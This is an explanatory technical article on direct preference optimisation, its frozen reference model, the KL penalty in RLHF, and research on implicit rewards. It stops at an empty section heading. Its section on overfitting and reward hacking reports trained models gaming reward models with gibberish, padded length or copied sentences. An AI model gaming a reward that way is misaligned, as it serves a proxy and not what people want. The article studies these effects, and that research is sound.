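# Direct preference optimisation and its frozen reference model: protection against overfitting and reward hacking

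## How are language models trained on preferences, and why keep a reference model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods also use a reference model, usually a copy of the language model made before preference training begins, whose weights stay fixed throughout. In RLHF, the reference model is used to keep the trained model close to its starting point, and people expected it to give the same protection in DPO.

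### Answers as probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y for any prompt x. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it as π(y | x).

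Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

log π(y | x) = log π(t₁ | x) + log π(t₂ | x, t₁) + log π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) + …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6 (all logarithms here are natural). Each further token adds a zero or negative term to the log-probability, so longer answers tend to have lower ones.

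Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of example answers, typically ones that people have written. This turns a model that continues text into one that responds to requests, but it is a crude way to teach quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the SFT objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it raises the probability of every example, including the poor ones.

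Comparisons supply some of the missing information. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Comparisons are easier to collect than marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores and that their scores drifted over time. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers closely, reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers on pairs. A model that reproduced every label in such data would also reproduce much of this noise.

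The usual way to turn noisy comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the prediction unchanged, a property on which the derivation of DPO later relies.

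### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, labellers compare them, and the developers fit a reward model to the results. The reward model is a separate network, commonly a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l its loss is

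−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13; if it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to finding the rewards that make the labellers' choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

The third stage trains the policy to score well on the reward model, with a deduction for moving away from the reference model π_ref:

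maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation E runs over prompts from the data and answers that the policy itself writes. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all answers y.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has shifted the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. It would be zero if the policy had not changed. If the reference model instead gives B a probability of only 0.01 and the policy raises this to 0.5, the divergence is 1.61. Lambert (2025) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty is large when the policy puts substantial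 probability on answers that the reference model considers unlikely.

The number β sets how heavily divergence from the reference is penalised relative to reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. If the reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and A has reward 1 and B reward 0, then with β = 1, raising A's probability to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of 0.37, a small net gain. Raising it to 0.99 adds 0.49 in total but incurs a penalty of 0.64, which leaves the policy worse off than at the start. With β = 0.1, the penalty at 0.99 is only 0.06, and the move is clearly worthwhile.

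Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so training estimates the divergence from samples. The policy generates answers, both models compute each answer's log-probability, and the average difference between the two is the estimate. The learning algorithm receives the score r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], so an answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference loses 2.3β. The algorithm is traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

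### The reasons for the penalty

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, credits the idea of using a copy of the initial model to regularise training to 2019 work by Jaques and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues then used it in the form of RLHF described above. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still include a KL term of this kind.

One reason to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model is that the reward model can be inaccurate. The reward model learns from a limited set of answers, mostly written by the fine-tuned model. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations, and some will be far too high. Training the policy to maximise reward will push it towards those answers, and the penalty discourages this.

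Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages of fiction, rewarding it according to how positive a classifier rated the text. The classifier had been trained on Amazon reviews, so nothing in its training determined how it would rate strings of random words. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model responded to unrelated passages with the same gibberish, which began with an exclamation mark and "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated this output 99.97% positive.

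The penalty is also meant to preserve the diversity of answers and prevent the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring one. Without it, the policy maximises expected reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if every score is right. *SuperHF* (2023) measured the effect with an alternative training method that also uses a reward model and a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model reached the highest rewards but its answers became nearly identical. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, rewards levelled off slightly lower and the similarity between answers hardly changed from that of the original model.

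In another experiment, Ziegler et al. replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many tokens without comparing it to a reference model. The model still produced gibberish, though it was more varied. A reference model provides information that the entropy bonus lacks about which texts are plausible.

How well the penalty protects diversity also depends on β. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, the best policy gives A more than 99.99% of the probability even with the penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the same point more generally. Under common settings, including weak regularisation, the optimum of the penalised objective is itself a concentrated distribution. In experiments reported in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), strengthening the penalty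 by raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made answers more diverse but lowered their reward-model scores.

Staying close to the reference does not make an answer good. During the Ziegler project, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL term. The reference therefore still kept the model's language natural, but the reward now favoured text that labellers would rate badly. The model wrote fluent, sexually explicit continuations, which the labellers had been instructed to rate very low.

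Some later work omits the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, does so on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks whether the final answer is correct, because learned reward models can be exploited. Such a rule is rarely available in preference training.

### Overfitting, reward hacking and over-optimisation

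Writers on RLHF use "overfitting" and "reward hacking" loosely, although the problems have different remedies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes the KL penalty as a guard against overfitting to the reward model, while *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses "reward hacking" for a policy's drift into unnatural language that the reward model scores highly.

Overfitting means learning chance patterns in the training pairs that do not hold for new ones. Suppose that in a few hundred pairs the chosen answer happens to contain a semicolon more often than the rejected one. A model that learns to favour semicolons will do better on those pairs but no better, or worse, on new pairs from the same labellers. Lambert's test for overfitting is the gap between the training score and the held-out score, which measure the same task on different data. More data and less training both help. Ziegler and colleagues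 trained their reward model for only one pass over the human labels to avoid overfitting.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for what people want without serving what they want. Length is the standard example. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy trained on that reward model could raise its score by padding its summaries. Such a bias need not come from a few unusual training pairs, and it can persist on new data.

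The reward model may also accurately reproduce a flaw in the human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser that copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate, so it was not purely a cheat, but it was not what the researchers had wanted. New comparisons from the same labellers would not have exposed the problem, because those labellers favoured copying.

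In over-optimisation, true quality starts to fall at some point in training while the stand-in measure keeps improving. Stiennon and colleagues produced this effect by training summarisers with a range of KL penalties against an early version of their reward model and asking labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with heavier optimisation, even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Reward hacking is the usual cause of this pattern, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) later measured in detail. Overfitting in the reward model can contribute, since it creates more errors for the policy to exploit.

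DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In place of the reward, it uses the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO implicitly optimises the same objective as RLHF, which is reward maximisation with a KL constraint. If so, DPO's frozen reference should protect against overfitting and reward hacking as well as the KL penalty does in RLHF. That claim needs testing, and one reason to doubt it is that RLHF applies its penalty to answers the policy generates during training, whereas DPO computes its loss only on answers already in the data.

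## How does DPO do without a separate reward model?

For any reward function, an exact formula gives the policy that maximises RLHF's penalised objective. Nobody can evaluate this formula in full for a real language model, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning to approximate that policy. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted the result into the loss that normally trains a reward model. The policy takes the reward model's place in this loss, so one round of training on preference pairs replaces the last two stages of RLHF.

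### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

which is the penalised objective with the KL divergence written out. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of

E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

This would be a KL divergence if the quantity under π were a probability distribution, but its values need not sum to 1. Dividing each value by their total, Z(x), makes them do so:

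π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all answers y.

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the reference model and the reward, so changing the policy does not affect it. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the sum of the probabilities at 1. The result is older than DPO, and the earliest work Rafailov and colleagues cite for it dates from 2007.

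Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.718 and e² = 7.389, which gives 0.5, 1.087 and 0.739. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 2.326, gives the optimal probabilities of about 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318. C has the highest reward but is still less likely than B because its reference probability was only 0.1. This policy scores 0.84 on the penalised objective. Leaving the policy unchanged would score 0.6, and putting all the probability on C would score −0.30, since the penalty of 2.30 is larger than the reward of 2.

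Halving β to 0.5 doubles the exponents, and the optimum becomes about 0.056, 0.332 and 0.612. C is now the most likely answer. B is less likely than it was under the reference model, although its reward of 1 is above the reference model's average of 0.6. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β · log Z(x). That threshold is 0.84 with β = 1 and 1.09 with β = 0.5, so B gains probability only with β = 1.

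Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model supplies the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and Z is the normalising constant. An answer with a very low prior probability therefore needs strong evidence to become likely. For one answer's probability to grow 1,000-fold relative to another's, its reward must be 6.9 higher when β = 1, but only 0.69 higher when β = 0.1.

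### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The first term is easy to compute because it needs only the log-probability of one answer under two models. The second is infeasible to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens each.

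Estimating Z(x) by sampling is unreliable because Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference model, and rare answers can dominate that average. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives one chance in a million to an answer with reward 2, while every other answer has reward 0. The true value of Z(x) is about 486, but a thousand samples will almost certainly miss the rare answer and give an estimate of 1. Rafailov and colleagues note that estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation even when a fitted reward model supplies the scores.

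DPO avoids the problem because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. The term β · log Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and drops out of the subtraction:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β · log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)).

In the example with β = 1, the log-ratio for B is log(0.467/0.4) = 0.156 and the log-ratio for A is log(0.215/0.5) = −0.844. They differ by 1, the same as the two rewards, so the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers B to A is σ(1) = 0.73. With β = 0.5, the log-ratios are −0.188 and −2.188. They differ by 2, and multiplying by β gives 1 again.

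The cancellation requires both answers to respond to the same prompt. It also works for rankings of more than two answers under the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as choosing the best answer from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. In the example, the order C, B, A has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49, whether calculated from the rewards or the log-ratios.

### The loss and the training procedure

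In practice the developers have the preferences and do not know the rewards. DPO therefore puts the trainable policy π where the derivation has π*, and adjusts it until it predicts the labels well. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

DPO uses the loss that trains a reward model in RLHF, but replaces the reward with β · log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

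At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. At the optimum for β = 1, the margin of B over A is 1, so the loss is 0.31 for a pair in which the labeller preferred B and 1.31 for a pair in which the labeller preferred A. If B wins 73% of these comparisons, the average loss is 0.58, the lowest any margin can give. A margin of 3 would raise it to 0.86.

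The correct margins determine the whole policy. A margin of 1 between B and A means B must be 2.17 times as probable as A, and a margin of 1 between C and B means C must be 0.68 times as probable as B. Since the probabilities must also sum to 1, the only solution is 0.215 for A, 0.467 for B and 0.318 for C. Given unlimited comparisons of these pairs and a policy that can take any distribution, training would therefore reach the RLHF optimum without computing Z or fitting a reward model.

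The DPO loss contains no KL term. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that the constraint applies only at the optimal solution and does not actively restrain the policy during training. The derivation assumes that the policy already has the form π*, which may not be true during training.

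The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example answers. Make two copies, one to train as the policy and one to freeze as the reference model.
2. Sample two answers to each prompt from the reference model and ask people which is better.
3. For each pair, compute the log-probability of both answers under both models, four numbers in all.
4. Subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's for each answer, multiply by β to get the implicit rewards, and compute the loss from the margin.
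5. Update the policy's weights to lower the loss, leave the reference model's weights alone, and return to step 3 with the next batch.

Rafailov and colleagues implemented the loss function in a few lines of code. By default, they used β = 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth, but they increased β to 0.5 for summarisation.

Most developers would rather reuse a public preference dataset than collect new labels, so the answers they train on come from somebody else's model. If that model is available, Rafailov and colleagues advise using it as the reference. If it is not, they advise fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers in the dataset and using the result, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the unknown source of the answers. They did this for a set of 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had released without the model that produced them. The substitute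 is only approximate, because it learns only from the chosen answers, while the original model also produced the rejected ones.

### Why the log-ratio form loses no generality

An ordinary reward model can give any score to any answer. DPO requires the reward to have the form β · log(π/π_ref), where the probabilities in π must sum to 1. This seems to restrict which preferences DPO can learn.

Rafailov and colleagues show that it is not one, by grouping rewards into classes. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends on the prompt alone:

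r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f.

Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, so preference data cannot distinguish between them. They also lead to the same optimal policy, so it doesn't matter for the penalised objective which one is correct. With β = 1, adding 10 to every reward multiplies both Z and each term in the formula for π* by e¹⁰, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

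By the theorem, every class contains a reward of the log-ratio form, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The proof starts with any reward r and its optimal policy π*. Subtracting β · log Z(x) from r changes it by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the new reward belongs to the same class. By the rearranged formula, this new reward equals β · log(π*/π_ref).

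Each class has exactly one such member for a given reference model and β. If two policies π and π′ gave equivalent log-ratio rewards, then π′ would equal π multiplied by a factor that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so that factor must be 1. For the three answers, the theorem picks out these rewards:

| Answer | Original reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Implicit reward, β = 0.5 |
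|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.215 | −0.844 | 0.056 | −1.094 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.156 | 0.332 | −0.094 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.318 | 1.156 | 0.612 | 0.906 |

Both columns of implicit rewards keep the original gaps of 1. A negative implicit reward means only that the policy assigns the answer a lower probability than the reference model does, not that the answer is bad.

The condition on the reference model usually holds, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. But Raheja and Pochhi warn that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is very small. The theorem also covers all possible distributions, and Korbak and colleagues point out that a given network may be unable to represent the optimal one. Even if it can, the theorem does not guarantee that training on a limited set of pairs will find it.

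### "Secretly a reward model"

The DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* because any language model, paired with a reference model, assigns an implicit reward to every answer. Training with the DPO loss fits this reward to the preference data. The trained model is already the optimal policy for the reward it has learned, so no reinforcement learning is needed. Developers can also use the model to rank new answers by their implicit rewards.

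DPO's implicit reward model often ranks answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds using the same starting models, data and loss, so that they differed only in how they calculated the reward. An ordinary reward model computes it from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one adds up token probabilities. After training on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated chat answers, the ordinary models ranked 75.2% of new pairs correctly and the implicit ones 64.6%. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had also found implicit models consistently worse, at sizes of 2 to 7 billion parameters. But when Razin and colleagues tested the chat-trained models on mathematics and code, the implicit ones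 did better, by 72.0% to 62.1%.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend heavily on exact wording. Raising the probability of one word at some point in an answer lowers the probability of its alternatives, including its synonyms. In a controlled test, the researchers trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four hand-written versions of each. Ordinary and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The reference model does not seem to be responsible, since the gap remained when the researchers left it out of the reward.

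An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, which counts against the alternative explanation that its task is harder because it must learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit models told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly better than the ordinary reward models, yet never produced a valid route.

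DPO scores an answer by the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, so a DPO-trained model may rank answers well that it would almost never write. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while its total probability of answering correctly is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference model's. When δ and β are both 1, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still produce a correct one fewer than three times in a billion.

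### Rewards for individual tokens

The derivation treats a whole answer as a single choice. The implicit reward is nevertheless a sum over tokens, as log-probabilities are, and each token t contributes

β · log(π(t | s) / π_ref(t | s)),

where s stands for the prompt and the text so far. This splits the reward arithmetically. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the pieces also have a meaning, by deriving DPO again with each token as a separate decision.

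Their derivation uses the value V(s) of an unfinished answer, which is the penalised reward that the best policy can expect to collect from that point on. For the optimal policy, each token's share satisfies

β · log(π*(t | s) / π_ref(t | s)) = r(s, t) + V(s′) − V(s),

where r(s, t) is any reward attached to the token itself and s′ is the text with the token added. The right-hand side measures how much the token improves the prospects of the answer. Reinforcement learning researchers call this an advantage. When the shares are added up over a whole answer, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the value of a finished answer is zero. What remains is the total reward minus the value at the prompt. Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt, so that value cancels as Z did, and the DPO loss comes out unchanged.

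The three answers show how this spreads credit. Suppose A is the word "No", and B and C both begin with "Yes" but differ in their second token. The reference model then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, and the optimal policy for β = 1 gives it 0.785, so the token gets a credit of log(0.785/0.5) = 0.45. No labeller rated the token itself, but it gets credit because it leads to the two better answers. The rest of B adds −0.30 and the rest of C adds 0.70, which gives the totals in the table, 0.156 and 1.156.

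In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for any training loss that defines the reward as this log-ratio. The sum over an unfinished answer lies between the average and the maximum implicit reward of the ways the reference model might complete it. For "Yes" the average is 0.36 and the maximum is 1.16. The sum moves towards the average when β is large and the maximum when β is small. Yuan and colleagues used such sums to score the steps of mathematical solutions, after training only on whether the final answers were right. Choosing among sampled solutions by these scores worked better than using a strong method that labels every step, and it took less than one thirty-eighth of the training data.

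There is less evidence that ordinary DPO training credits the right tokens. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and altered two details, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. A DPO-trained model's token rewards changed clearly at both errors but barely elsewhere. This is an illustration, and the researchers call for larger studies. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a contrary example, in which DPO's token rewards were imprecise and a modified method identified the critical words better. DPO and the modified method performed similarly on whole answers, correctly ranking 72.2% and 73.6% of held-out pairs.

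The token rewards also shift during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked their size in a DPO run and found that the overall ranking of tokens moved steadily towards its final order. However, the fifth of tokens with the largest rewards during training overlapped only partly with the fifth that had the largest rewards at the end.

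## What does the frozen reference do in each training step?

In DPO, the reference model affects how strongly each preference pair updates the policy, but not the direction of that pair's update.

### One fixed number per pair

The margin contains four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference. Grouping them by model gives

margin = β · {[log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]}.

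The first square bracket is the policy's gap between the two answers, and the second is the reference's gap. A negative gap means the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. The code published by Rafailov and colleagues computes the loss in this form.

The reference's weights and the answers stay fixed during training, so the reference's gap for a pair is the same at every step. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes it as a constant offset for each example. Developers can compute the gaps before training, store one number per pair (about 61,000 for UltraFeedback's training set) and remove the reference model from memory.

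The reference is usually a copy of the starting policy, so the number records where the policy began. LLaMA-Factory and TRL, two common training tools, make this copy by default, according to *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026). In the paper's runs that skipped fine-tuning, the reference was the raw Llama-3.1-8B model.

### The gradient and its weight

Training changes the policy's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one pair the gradient is

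−β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)],

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises an answer's log-probability fastest. A step therefore pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. The reference's gap is a constant with no gradient of its own, so it drops out of the square bracket and survives only in the factor σ(−margin), the pair's weight.

The weight is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer wins the comparison. When the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, with a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88. It falls to 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It never reaches zero, so every pair continues to affect the update.

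Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, call the reference a "data weight adjuster" and note that when the policy and the reference start out identical, every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. After that, the weight depends only on how far the policy's gap has moved since the start. An ordinary DPO reference therefore cannot single out doubtful labels, because two pairs whose gaps have each moved by 3 get the same weight even if the reference agreed with one label and disagreed with the other.

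β appears twice in the gradient. The β at the front scales every pair's pull equally, and common optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel this by adjusting for the typical size of recent gradients. The β inside the margin determines how far the policy moves before the pull fades. The weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of 2.9. To get there, the policy's gap must move by 2.9 with β = 1, by 29 with β = 0.1 and by 294 with β = 0.01.

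Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, raising log π(y_w | x) and lowering log π(y_l | x). On Reddit summarisation, the model wrote a few relevant words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They left this method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its answers were mostly meaningless. They attribute this to the lack of any limit on how far training lowers log π(y_l | x). A log-probability has no minimum, so the unweighted loss can keep falling as rejected answers become less likely.

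This result shows that DPO needs a weight that shrinks, but not that it needs a reference model, since a weight based on the policy's gap alone would also shrink. The reference affects training only through the weight. Without the weight, the reference would only subtract a constant from the loss, which would not change the gradient.

### A worked pair

Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −36. The gap, chosen minus rejected, is −4, so the reference is about 55 times as likely to produce the rejected answer as the chosen one. The policy starts with the same values. The table shows how they change as training raises the policy's log-probability for the chosen answer and lowers it for the rejected one.

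| Policy's log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Policy's gap | Margin, β = 0.1 | Weight | Loss | Margin, β = 1 | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −36 | −4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| −39, −38 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.554 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| −38.5, −38.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.513 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

In the second row, the chosen answer has gained 1 relative to the reference and the rejected answer has lost 2. The implicit reward is now higher for the chosen answer, but the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely under the policy. The pair's weight has already fallen by nine tenths from its initial value if β = 1, but only slightly if β = 0.1.

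### Ranking by raw probability

Many DPO-trained models are in the position of the second row. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a model gives the chosen answer at least as much raw probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested did so on fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. DPO had hardly changed the figure. On a set of AlpacaFarm pairs, each judged by several people, Zephyr 7B went from 41.5% before DPO to 42.1% after it, and Tulu 2 7B went from 41.9% to 42.1%.

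Those models had learned from other preference data, so Chen and colleagues also trained models of three sizes on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and tested them on the training pairs. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest in a run with Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because margins had grown on pairs already in the right order.

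They prove that if the reference's log-probability for the rejected answer is higher than for the preferred one by c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). For the worked pair c is 4, which gives the losses in the table's last row. Real gaps can be far larger. In one dialogue, a user says they will check a service's reviews, and the labeller preferred a long paragraph of further advice to the reply "You're welcome." Here c was 457.6. With β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰. It was 3.05, above the initial 0.693, so training had made the policy favour the rejected answer even more strongly than the reference did.

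Raw probability is a harsh test for such pairs because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with probabilities adjusted for length. The scores of four preference-trained models on the AlpacaFarm pairs rose from 40–42% to 53–54%, still close to chance.

A wrong raw ranking is not necessarily a training failure, because the ideal policy may keep it. If a share α of people prefer the chosen answer, the optimum for both DPO and RLHF satisfies

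π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β).

Suppose 75% of people prefer the chosen answer in the worked pair. With β = 1, the optimal policy triples the reference's odds of 1 to 55, so the rejected answer is still about 18 times as likely as the chosen one. The policy in the table's second row would have moved too far, because its margin of 3 would be optimal only if 95% of people preferred the chosen answer. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes the chosen answer roughly 1,100 times as likely as the rejected one.

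So perfect training would correct most pairs at the values of β that developers normally use. Chen and colleagues used the AlpacaFarm votes to calculate ideal scores for the same four models, trying values of β from 0.01 to 10. Each model's median ideal score was between 93% and 99% without the length adjustment, while the actual scores were 40–42%.

The shrinking weight explains only part of this shortfall. With β = 0.1, the example pair still has a weight of 0.40 when the two answers become equally likely, so it would keep changing the model if training continued. But training is usually short. Most of Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest held-out loss after one pass through the data, and further training led to overfitting.

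A smaller β gives more correct rankings. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and tested it on held-out pairs:

| β | Implicit reward correct | Raw probability correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The implicit reward was already fairly accurate at β = 0.1, and lowering β mostly brought the raw ranking's accuracy closer to it. But a better raw ranking does not guarantee a better model. At β = 0.005, Tulu 2 ranked 68.0% of pairs correctly by raw probability, up from 46.2% at β = 0.1, but its answers degenerated. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this in their Pythia run, where they had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with the reference's as training went on. The model's win rate and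 ranking accuracy rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept improving.

### Pairs on which the reference favours the rejected answer

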